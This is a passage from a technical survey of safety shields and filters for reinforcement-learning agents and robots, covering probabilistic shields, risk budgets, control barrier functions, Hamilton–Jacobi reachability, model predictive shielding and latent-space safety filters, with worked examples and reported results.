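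Large models also take a long time to analyse in advance. Jansen and colleagues needed almost six hours of computing for their largest version of Pac-Man. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a shield that computes the risks while the robot is on its way to its next decision, and only for situations it could soon reach. In a two-player version of the game Snake, each computation took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon. With a horizon of 15, the shielded snake never lost through a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of games, compared with 54% for an unshielded one.

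### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that these difficulties are not just a matter of poor design. They set two requirements for a shield with a given limit on the probability of failure:

- **Strong safety:** whatever the policy proposes, the shielded robot fails with at most the limit's probability.
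- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy already respects the limit, the shield never changes its choices.

Worst-case shields meet both requirements when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield meets both.

Their example limits the probability of failure to 0.5. The robot's first move takes it left or right with equal probability. Each side offers a careful action, which is always safe, and a risky action, which always ends in failure. A policy that takes the risky action on only one side, whether left or right, fails half the time, so it stays within the limit. A policy that takes it on both sides always fails.

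If the shield blocks the risky action when the robot is on the left, it interferes with a safe policy, the one that takes risks only on the left. So the shield has to permit the risky action on the left and, by the same reasoning, on the right. But then the policy that takes both risks gets through unchanged and always fails.

The limit on the probability of failure applies across all the runs a policy could produce, but the shield observes only one of them. When the robot is on the left, the shield cannot tell from the robot's past behaviour what the policy would have done on the right. It could find out only by analysing the policy itself, which shields are meant to avoid.

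### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can meet both requirements in general, Heck and colleagues study designs that relax one of them. Their optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on every branch it did not enter. For each choice, the shield calculates how much the choice raises the smallest achievable probability of failure, multiplies this increase by the probability of having reached that point, and adds the result to a running total. This total may not exceed the limit on the probability of failure minus the smallest achievable probability at the start. If a choice would take the total above this amount, the shield permits only the safest actions.

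This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that, at any moment, the choices made so far are consistent with some safe policy. In the two-branch example, the risky action on either branch adds 0.5 × 1 to the tally, which equals the allowance of 0.5. The shield therefore permits the risky action on both branches, and the robot can fail every time.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have taken every risk in the branches that the robot did not enter. It permits only the safest actions until the policy has acted safely enough to keep the overall risk within the limit under that assumption. This gives strong safety, but in the two-branch example it rules out both risky actions. Its guarantee about interference is weak because it may block a choice whenever some unsafe policy would have acted the same way so far.

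A saturated shield fixes in advance which risks to permit. In the example, it might permit the risky action on only one side, left or right, or split the allowance by permitting it half the time on each side. A saturated shield has strong safety and is as permissive as possible, meaning that it cannot permit another policy without exceeding the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one exactly.

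A program can build an approximate shield from a log of the policy's past choices. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then considers the logged choices one by one, and permits a choice if even the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield allows would keep the probability of failure within the limit. The order matters because accepting a risky choice that brings no benefit can leave too little room under the limit for a useful one.

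An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each run. The update must not happen during a run. In the two-branch example, a shield that updated during the run would allow the risky action on whichever branch the robot was on, and the robot would always fail.

The table shows results from Heck and colleagues for a simulated delivery drone on a 21 × 15 grid. The policy ignored safety and, without a shield, failed with probability 0.912. The maximum allowed failure probability was 0.2. The classical shield in the first row permits only the safest actions.

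| Shield | Guaranteed to stay within the limit? | Probability of failure | Choices permitted | Checks per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Yes | 0 | 16% | 2,200 | 11 MB |
| Optimistic | No | 0.586 | 97% | 1,500 | 10 MB |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 0 | 16% | 1,700 | 10 MB |
| Near-saturated, built from a log | Yes | 0.200 | 74% | 1,800 | 126 MB |
| Near-saturated, built online | Yes | 0.197 | 73% | 900 | 99 MB |

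The optimistic shield's risk of failure was nearly three times the permitted risk. The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical one in this test and nearly all the others. The near-saturated shields used almost all of the permitted risk and allowed more than four times as many choices as the classical shield, but used about ten times as much memory.

In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, the policy's probability of failure was 0.125, already below the limit of 0.2. The classical shield still permitted only 2% of the policy's choices, while the near-saturated shield built from a log permitted 97%.

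Heck and colleagues also tested an additive δ-shield, which allows a fixed increase in risk instead of a fixed ratio. On the drone grid in the table, it did better than the near-saturated shields, permitting 92% of choices with a failure probability of 0.139. That result was lucky, since the shield does not guarantee it. In a power-management task, the same kind of shield permitted every choice and the system failed with probability 0.479, even when the limit was 0.01.

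The near-saturated shield built from a log was no more permissive than the classical shield when the policy acted at random on a smaller drone grid. A random policy seldom repeats the same sequence of choices, which probably makes its log less useful. A version that ignored the history permitted 81% of choices in that test, compared with 72%, but it was much more restrictive in most of the other grid tests.

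The online version also slows down as runs get longer. On the smaller drone grid, it handled 2,200 checks per second with 10-step runs but only 300 with 200-step runs. The slower rate, about 3 milliseconds per check, is still fast enough for many high-level robot decisions.

### Giving the policy a risk budget

The two-branch problem disappears if the policy must set in advance how much risk it will take on each branch. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) does this by adding a number to the state. Each state s becomes a pair (s, q), where q is the remaining risk budget, the largest probability of failure allowed from that point on. At the start, q equals the limit for the whole run.

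At each step, the policy chooses an action a and a new budget q(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield accepts only combinations that satisfy two conditions:

```
Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q
q(s′) ≥ β(s′)   for every next state s′
```

The first condition means that the budget cannot rise on average. The second stops the policy from setting a budget at s′ below the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. β(s′) is an upper bound on that probability, and it equals 1 if s′ is unsafe. The policy may also choose among actions at random, in which case the first condition applies to the average over its choices.

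These conditions keep the probability of failure within the limit. A run that has failed has a budget of 1, and every other run has a budget of at least 0. The probability of having failed by any given time is therefore at most the average budget at that time. The average never rises, so it is at most the original limit. This holds for runs of any length, including infinite ones, and for any policy that satisfies the two conditions.

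In the earlier example with actions A and B, the limit was 0.1 and B failed with probability 0.1. Choosing B once uses up the whole budget, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q(s′) exceeds 0.1 unless q(s′) is 0. From then on the robot has to choose A.

With a limit of 0.2, the budget after surviving one B is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. This is slightly more than 0.2 − 0.1 because the remaining budget only has to cover the 90% of runs that survived. The method therefore partly addresses the complaint that shields with memory restrict a robot for risks it has already survived.

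In the two-branch example, the policy has to divide its budget before it knows which branch it will enter. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, so both safy policies remain possible. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that receive only the policy's choice of actions. But because the policy has to learn to manage a budget, an engineer cannot simply attach this shield to an existing policy, as they could an ordinary post-shield.

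Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if β is exact, the best policy under their shield earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit. If β is approximate and some policy has a risk strictly below the limit, the reward approaches this optimum as the approximation improves. Ordinary value iteration, which repeatedly applies a recursion like the one given earlier, approaches the true risk from below, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. The researchers therefore compute β with interval iteration, which also provides an upper bound.

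Tests of the method covered a data-streaming task, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states relevant to safety. The limits on the probability of failure ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, and the shielded learner stayed within them throughout training. It also earned more reward than two standard methods of constrained reinforcement learning. Its larger state and action spaces made it learn somewhat more slowly than an unshielded learner, and much more slowly when it had to find a safe way past lava instead of going straight ahead.

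The guarantee requires knowing which states are unsafe and the probability of every transition that affects safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call the safety dynamics of the MDP. The risk of the safest policy must also be no higher than the limit. Otherwise, no budget satisfies the conditions.

*RECREG* (2026) uses a simpler risk budget, with an allowance for each step fixed in advance. Its shield permits an action only if the robot could then switch to a backup policy and keep the remaining risk within that step's allowance. If the backup policy meets the overall limit from the start and the allowances add up to no more than that limit, the total risk stays within it. For a 20-step flight with a limit of 5%, equal allowances would be 0.25% per step. This budget is easy to check but wasteful, because risk-free steps leave their allowances unused while the shield would block any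 useful action with a risk of 1%.

Other methods try to avoid relying on known probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) replaces β with a learned estimate of the risk, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and its theory mainly covers deterministic environments. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model with error margins from data and guarantees the limit only with a stated level of confidence.

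## Shields for continuous robot motion

The shields described so far work with a finite list of states. A moving robot's position and speed vary continuously, so its shield needs a formula or a simulation instead. Engineers mainly use four constructions: control barrier functions, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, model predictive shielding and predictive safety filters. Each one tests whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking the policy's proposed action from its current state.

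For example, a shield might have to stop a robot that is driving straight at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². At speed v the robot needs v²/(2 × 4) metres to stop, which is 0.5 metres at 2 m/s. Commands take 0.1 seconds to reach the brakes, and the robot travels another 0.2 metres in that time. The shield must therefore send the brake command while the wall is at least 0.7 metres away. This minimum distance grows with speed, from 0.225 metres at 1 m/s to 2.4 metres at 4 m/s.

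### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives each state a number. The number is zero or more in the set of states where the shield will keep the robot, and negative everywhere else. For the robot and the wall, with d for the gap, a suitable function is the room to spare:

```
h = d − 0.1v − v²/8
```

At 2 m/s, h is zero when the gap is 0.7 metres. At a gap of 0.3 metres, h is −0.4, so the robot can no longer avoid the wall, although it has not hit it yet. The set that the shield protects therefore leaves out some states that are not yet failures, as the winning region does. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) notes that this is usually unavoidable.

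The shield limits how fast h can fall. If ḣ is the rate of change of h, the condition is

```
ḣ ≥ −αh
```

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. While h is large it may fall quickly, but it has to level off as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. It follows that h is always at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

In many robot models, the state x changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the command. The condition is then a linear constraint on u, and the shield can find the nearest allowed command by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

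```
choose u to minimise   ‖u − u_policy‖²
subject to             ∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)
                       u within the actuator limits
```

If h is a valid control barrier function, every state has at least one allowed command that satisfies the condition. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form of the resulting guarantee, which is that if h is zero or above when the robot starts, it stays zero or above.

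For the robot and the wall, u is the acceleration. Once a command takes effect, h changes at the rate −v − uv/4, so the condition becomes u ≤ −4 + 4αh/v. With α = 4 and a speed of 2 m/s, this is u ≤ −4 + 8h. The shield lets the policy hold this speed until the gap is 1.2 metres. If the robot were still moving at 2 m/s, the shield would brake at 2 m/s² at a gap of 0.95 metres and at the full 4 m/s² at 0.7 metres. A larger α makes the braking later and more abrupt. These figures assume that the speed stays constant until the command takes effect. Once the robot is slowing down, the shield has to predict its gap and speed 0.1 seconds ahead from the commands already sent.

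In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) developed the method with cars in mind and included performance goals in the same quadratic program. *Control barrier function based quadratic programs with application to adaptive cruise control* demonstrates it on a car that must follow another at a safe distance with limited engine and brake force.

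The guarantee covers only safety, and the corrections can prevent the robot from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how adding a filter to a controller that would always reach its target can make the robot stop elsewhere, circle forever or drift away without limit. The guarantee also assumes that the motion equations are exact. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a robot subject to disturbances stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, though not necessarily the original.

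### When the actuators are too weak

A badly chosen barrier function can demand more than the motors or brakes can deliver. Suppose the designer uses the gap itself, h = d, and there is no delay. The gap changes at the rate −v, which does not contain the command, so the condition on h gives only a speed limit, v ≤ α₁d. The designer then has to apply the same kind of condition to the speed limit, which produces a high-order control barrier function:

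```
u ≤ −α₁v + α₂(α₁d − v)
```

With α₁ = 4, a robot 0.5 metres from the wall may travel at up to 2 m/s. At that speed the bracket is zero, and the condition requires braking at 8 m/s², twice what the brakes can do. The quadratic program then has no solution, even though full braking would just stop the robot in time. Changing α₂ does not help, because it multiplies the bracket, which is zero. Lowering α₁ to 2 solves the problem for speeds up to 2 m/s, but the robot then has to stay at least 1 metre from the wall when travelling at 2 m/s. The earlier function, based on the braking distance, avoids this problem because full braking always stops h from falling.

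Safety limits can also conflict. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study an object that moves along a line under five limits and can accelerate by at most 2 in either direction. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, one limit requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, more than the object can produce, so no command is acceptable. The researchers halved the gains (the α values) that set the speed limits near the two position boundaries, which shrank the region in which the filter must keep the object and excluded this state. They then proved that an acceptable command exists everywhere in the smaller region if the remaining gain is at least 7/19.

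Mousavi and colleagues' method tests this before deployment by solving a linear program, and it can also show when no choice of the final gain will help. The proof covers only linear systems with linear limits, but they also tried the filter on a nonlinear aircraft simulation. An existing filter kept roll rate and sideslip within their limits but let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above the limit of 0.008 g. The new filter kept all three within their limits, with a peak load of 0.00771 g. This result comes from one simulated manoeuvre, and the proof does not cover it.

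The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a safety filter needs both a fallback for when its optimisation fails and up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the safe region instead of relying on a designer to guess it. It starts with a function ℓ(x), the distance from state x to failure, which is negative once the robot has failed. The value function V(x) is the smallest distance that will ever occur from x onwards if the robot acts as well as possible and disturbances are as harmful as possible. For a model with time steps, it satisfies

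```
V(x) = min{ ℓ(x),  max over u of min over w of V(next state) }
```

where w is the disturbance. A program can start with V = ℓ at every point of a grid and apply this equation until the values stop changing. The states where V is at least zero are the continuous counterpart of the winning region.

The simplest filter accepts every command while V is positive and applies the safest one when V reaches zero. If the calculation is exact and the real disturbances stay within the modelled bounds, the robot never fails and the filter never intervenes earlier than it has to. For the robot and the wall, V equals the room to spare, d − 0.1v − v²/8, so the shield brakes at 0.7 metres. If the obstacle could shift up to 0.3 metres towards the robot, V would be 0.3 metres lower and the shield would have to brake at 1 metre.

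As with finite models, each extra variable multiplies the number of states. A four-legged robot with 12 leg joints has 24 variables for joint angles and speeds alone, so a grid with 100 values per variable would need 10⁴⁸ points. The program may also have to recompute everything when the surroundings change.

Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. This makes the computation feasible for robots with more state variables, but errors in the network can invalidate the proof. *Safety with Agency* (2025) combines ideas from reachability and barrier functions in a filter for assisted motor racing. It notes that safety filters remain computationally hard to build for systems with many variables and complex dynamics.

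### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding checks only the state that the robot is about to enter, so it doesn't have to calculate the safe region. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), the shield simulates the policy's action for one step and then the backup controller for up to N steps. If the backup controller safely brings the simulated robot to a state where it can remain safe forever, such as standing still, the shield accepts the policy's action. Otherwise, the shield uses the backup controller's action.

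Suppose the wall robot's shield makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. At 2 m/s, the robot travels 0.1 metres in one more step, then needs 0.7 metres for the delay and braking. The shield therefore accepts the step if the gap is at least 0.8 metres and otherwise brakes at once.

The safety proof uses the same induction as for finite shields, but replaces the winning region with the set of states from which the backup controller can recover. If the test fails, the backup controller continues the recovery that the shield checked one step earlier. The shield can also reject an action when it runs out of computing time, and the guarantee still holds. The theorem requires deterministic, fully known dynamics, and Bastani also assumes accurate perception of obstacles.

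The backup controller has one part that brings the robot to rest and another that keeps it there. The first part can itself be a learned policy, because the shield tests it in simulation each time. A poor policy reduces performance but not safety. If the robot had no way of coming to rest, the shield would have to keep it at rest permanently.

Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, extended the method to random disturbances. Their shield repeats the simulation K times with different disturbances and accepts the action only if every simulated recovery succeeds. If the true chance of failed recovery were more than ε, then K successes in a row would have a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴷ. To keep that below δ, the shield needs

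```
K ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ε))
```

For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 59 simulations. The result limits the risk of a single step. To limit the risk over an endless run, the shield must reduce ε and δ at each step so that they add up to the overall limits. With overall limits of 0.05, the published schedule requires 114 simulations at the first step and about 4.2 million at the hundredth. Bastani and colleagues expect practical systems to use constant values and accept the per-step guarantee. The proof also requires bounded disturbances and sufficiently smooth dynamics.

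The researchers tested the shield on a cart that has to balance a pole while moving, and on a bicycle that has to pass two obstacles. The shielded policy was safe in all 100 simulated runs of each task, even after they added noise and, for the bicycle, made the obstacles four times as wide. The unshielded policy performed very poorly in these altered settings. Even with no failures in 100 runs, the shielded policy's true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

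In about half the runs with the original obstacles, the shield kept the bicycle safe by stopping it permanently. With the wider obstacles, the bicycle spent almost all its time at rest. Decision time was also a limitation. With ε = δ = 0.05, each decision for the cart took 0.39 seconds, down from 57 seconds with an earlier method, but in 0.39 seconds the wall robot would travel 0.78 metres, which is more than its stopping distance.

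### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan instead of testing a fixed recovery manoeuvre. At each step it solves a problem of this form:

```
choose u₀, u₁, … to minimise   ‖u₀ − u_policy‖²
subject to   the model's equations of motion
             every predicted state safe
             every command within the actuator limits
             the last state in a set where a known controller stays safe
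```

The robot carries out only u₀, and the filter then solves the problem again. If the policy's action fits into a safe plan, u₀ equals that action. If not, u₀ is the closest action that does fit. The guarantee comes from the last line of constraints. If the model is exact, these constraints ensure that after carrying out u₀, the robot can safely finish the rest of the plan and then switch to the known controller. The next problem therefore also has a solution, and a safe plan will always exist as long as there is one at the start.

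This filter can do no better than brake when the robot is heading toward a wall. If the obstacle is a narrow post, the filter may find a plan that steers around it, so it can let the robot approach faster than a shield whose only backup is braking.

The optimisation is easy for linear systems but much harder for nonlinear ones. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses racing as a more demanding benchmark because many practical demonstrations of safety methods had involved small or nearly linear systems that stayed well within their limits. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) replaces the exact search with random sampling. The filter keeps the last safe plan as a backup and overrides the policy only if every sampled plan fails. The sampling provides a probabilistic limit on unnecessary overrides.

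A standard predictive filter does not ensure that the robot's motion is stable. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add constraints that make the system converge to a target or follow a reference path, and demonstrate them on a driver-assistance task.

### Choosing between the constructions

In the example of the robot and the wall, all four constructions can produce nearly the same braking point, because braking is the only way to avoid a collision and the braking distance has a simple formula. The differences between the constructions matter for robots with more variables and more ways of avoiding danger.

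| Construction | Computation | Main cause of unnecessary overrides | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A small quadratic program at each step | A safe set that is too small, or a low α | Equations of motion and a valid barrier function |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A very large calculation beforehand, then a quick lookup | Disturbance bounds that are too wide | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances |
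| Model predictive shielding | One or many simulations at each step | A weak backup controller | An accurate simulator and states where the backup controller stays safe |
| Predictive safety filter | A search over future commands at each step | A short planning horizon or a small final safe set | A model suited to optimisation and the final safe set |

All four depend on their models, as the finite shields do. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists known dynamics as a requirement of shielding in general.

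### Safer footholds for a walking robot

Walking robots are especially hard to model because their feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) address this in *Shield-Loco* with a predictive filter that changes where the robot puts its feet. They used a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, with a learned policy that turns desired footholds into joint movements 50 times a second.

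The filter simulates the planned steps with a full physics model and does nothing if it finds no collision. Otherwise, it generates 512 random variations of the next five footsteps and moves any foothold that lands on an obstacle to nearby clear ground. It simulates each variation, scores it for safety and walking performance, and combines them into a new plan, giving the best ones the most weight. It does this three times in each planning cycle and runs about three cycles a second. Meanwhile, the policy keeps following the latest footholds, so a slow calculation does not make the robot fall.

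In simulation, the robot crossed ground cluttered with objects such as phones, packages and cables. With the filter, it touched an obstacle in about 30 time steps per run on average, fewer than with no filter, a barrier-function filter or a reachability filter. But the two alternative filters modelled the robot as a unicycle, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of a full physics model than for the way the filter was constructed.

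More planning did not always make the robot safer. The table shows results for the best version of the filter.

| Search rounds per cycle | Unsafe planning steps | Time steps in contact with an obstacle | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 0.13 s |
| 3 | 9.1 | 28.6 | 0.26 s |
| 6 | 6.5 | 45.8 | 0.64 s |

With six rounds, the plans were safer but the robot touched obstacles more often, because the plans were out of date by the time they arrived. Most of the remaining contacts came from legs swinging between footholds or from extra steps that the policy took on its own, and better footholds cannot prevent either.

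The robot also completed all its runs on real hardware, with an external computer doing the planning. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that their method has no safety guarantee. It treats collisions as large penalties instead of strict constraints, the random search can settle on a poor plan, and the plan may fail if the policy misses the chosen footholds. The filter also needs to know the shape and position of every obstacle in advance.

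### Training a policy with its filter

When a filter is added after training, the policy can keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with the filter in place avoids this. Two simulated Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, where the robot approaching faster is considered at fault.

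To build the filter, the researchers first trained a cautious fallback policy against an opponent that tried to make it fail. This training also produced a neural network that estimates how safe each action is, a learned approximation to the reachability value. The filter searches for the action closest to the policy's proposal that this network rates as safe, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The researchers then trained the game-playing policies with the filter on and used the same filter in the matches.

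Wu and colleagues prove a two-player counterpart of Oh and colleagues' result about perfect filters. If two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, neither player can do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The theorem does not cover opponents that may take unsafe actions or the learned, approximate filter used in the experiments.

In the simulated tournament, the robots trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, compared with 56% for the best rival method. They committed safety violations in 10% of games, even though the filter was running throughout. Each figure comes from 31,200 games, so chance in individual matches has little effect on it, although results also varied between training runs.

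Adding the same filter to the rival policies after training made them safer but not much better at the game. Their rates of violation-free games rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, while their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut one rival's win rate from 68.1% to 46% and barely changed its safety. The robots trained with the filter won 77.5% of games in that version and avoided violations in 87.9%.

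The researchers also had a real robot play against a person, with ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. The policy trained with the filter succeeded in seven rounds in each role and committed three violations in total. The next-best policy, trained without a filter, succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender, and committed six violations. With so few rounds, the difference could easily be due to chance. Another policy committed no violations as defender but never stopped the person from scoring, because it moved passively across the field instead of challenging the attacker.

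## Shields for policies that act from camera images

The constructions for continuous motion need the robot's exact state, a model of how it changes, and a formula that separates safe states from failures. A robot that picks up an open bag of sweets may have none of these. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this task to study failures that are hard to describe geometrically. A formula for "about to spill" would have to cover the shape of the soft bag, the position of every sweet inside it, and how both respond to the gripper and the table. The cameras cannot see into the bag, so the robot could not measure these quantities even if someone wrote the formula. Crushing is similarly hard to define because the force a carton can withstand depends on its stiffness, its contents and the gripper's position.

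Policies that act from images do not supply the missing state, meaning the positions and speeds that a shield would need. A diffusion policy, for example, outputs only actions. It learns from human demonstrations to turn random numbers, step by step, into a sequence of actions that suits the current camera images. But a spill is easy to recognise in a picture once it has happened, and Nakamura and colleagues build their shield from labelled pictures.

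### Reachability inside a learned model

Their latent safety filter replaces each missing ingredient with a neural network. For the bag task, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs of a robot arm: 1,000 in which it moved randomly, 150 in which it picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which it spilled the contents. They used these runs to train a world model, which has two parts. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

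The researchers then labelled by hand the images that showed a spill, and trained a classifier ℓ(z) to give positive numbers for safe latent states and negative numbers for failures. This classifier takes the place of the distance to failure in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and the value function has almost the same form as before:

```
V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z),  max over a of E[V(z′)] }
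```

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a, E is the average over its predictions, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes the calculation converge. Each latent state contains nearly 100,000 numbers, too many to compute V on a grid, so the researchers approximated V by reinforcement learning. The learning uses only the world model's predictions, so it requires no more spills on the real robot. It also produces a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value.

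At runtime, the filter predicts the latent state each proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold to 0.3 on the real robot, citing numerical errors and delays. Discounting is another reason not to use zero. Suppose ℓ is 1 before a spill and −1 afterwards, and a spill n steps away has become unavoidable. The formula then gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, V is negative only if the spill is at most six steps away, but it is below 0.3 up to nine steps away.

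### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car with an obstacle, where they could calculate the right answer exactly. Starting from 250 states in which a collision was avoidable, the image-based safety policy avoided it in 240. A policy that learned from the car's true position and heading avoided it in 246, so working from images reduced performance only slightly in this simple task.

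In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one unsafe run, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

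Nakamura and colleagues trained a weak and a strong diffusion policy to lift the real bag of Skittles. The weak policy learned from people who lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the Skittles in. Without the seal, it spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost a single Skittle. The strong policy, which had learned to grasp the bag by the middle, lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter. The filter therefore helped the weak policy without hindering the strong one, although 15 runs are too few to detect a small effect.

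The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table with a black cloth. But it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the transition model had not been trained on how they move.

Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation of the filter has no formal assurance, and errors can enter through the world model, the classifier and the learned value function. The formula also averages over predicted outcomes, whereas the reachability calculation for known dynamics used the worst case. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence of safety. The tests of this filter provide only empirical evidence.

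### What the latent state leaves out

A latent filter can act only on information that reaches the latent state. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It succeeded in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with only the ordinary camera, because wax looks much the same at safe and unsafe temperatures.

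In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera showed spills clearly but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Accuracy scores can hide such gaps. A simple classifier given only the camera image judged correctly whether the wax was overheating 87% of the time, but most images showed safe wax. The researchers estimated that the camera removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80% for infrared. Training the world model with infrared images improved safety even when the robot later had only the ordinary camera, though it also made the robot more cautious.

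An encoder can also discard information that is plainly visible in the camera image. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block at a random position. They made 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The world model had been trained only to predict the ball's motion, without safety labels, and its latent state contained almost no information about the block. A safety filter that used this latent state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs told apart to only 10%. A separate, smaller encoder trained only on safety labels reached 86%.

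Mootz and colleagues gave all three filters the same statistical guarantee. They used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold from held-out unsafe actions, so that the chance of accepting a new unsafe action is at most a chosen level, here 2%. They prove that this bound holds for any encoder, however poor, if new unsafe actions come from the same source as the held-out ones. If braking also reliably keeps the ball safe, the chance of leaving the recoverable states in one step is at most 2% too.

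A filter with a poor encoder keeps this guarantee but refuses more safe actions. The filter on the world model's own latent state refused 30% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the one with the separate encoder. A planner steering the ball reached 39% of reachable goals with the first filter and 72% with the second, the same as with no filter.

The 2% is also an average over all dangers. The first filter accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block, so a user who cares about one kind of accident needs to calibrate the filter for it separately. The held-out actions were also random, so the bound does not strictly apply to actions chosen by a planner.

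### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A world model can also predict unrealistic outcomes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that drives into a region missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a filter that relies on the prediction lets it drive on.

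Their filter, UNISafe, treats such unfamiliar situations as failures. The researchers train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement, u. The measure separates disagreement due to lack of data from randomness that all the networks expect. If u exceeds a limit c, the transition counts as a failure, which changes the classifier's output to

```
min{ ℓ(z),  κ(c − u) }
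```

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The rest of the reachability calculation stays the same, so the safety policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
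|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the unfiltered failure rate, but it overrode the policy about five times as often as the plain latent filter did. The researchers also replayed 50 Jenga runs on a real robot, all of which had originally ended with the tower collapsing. UNISafe prevented more of these collapses than the plain filter did.

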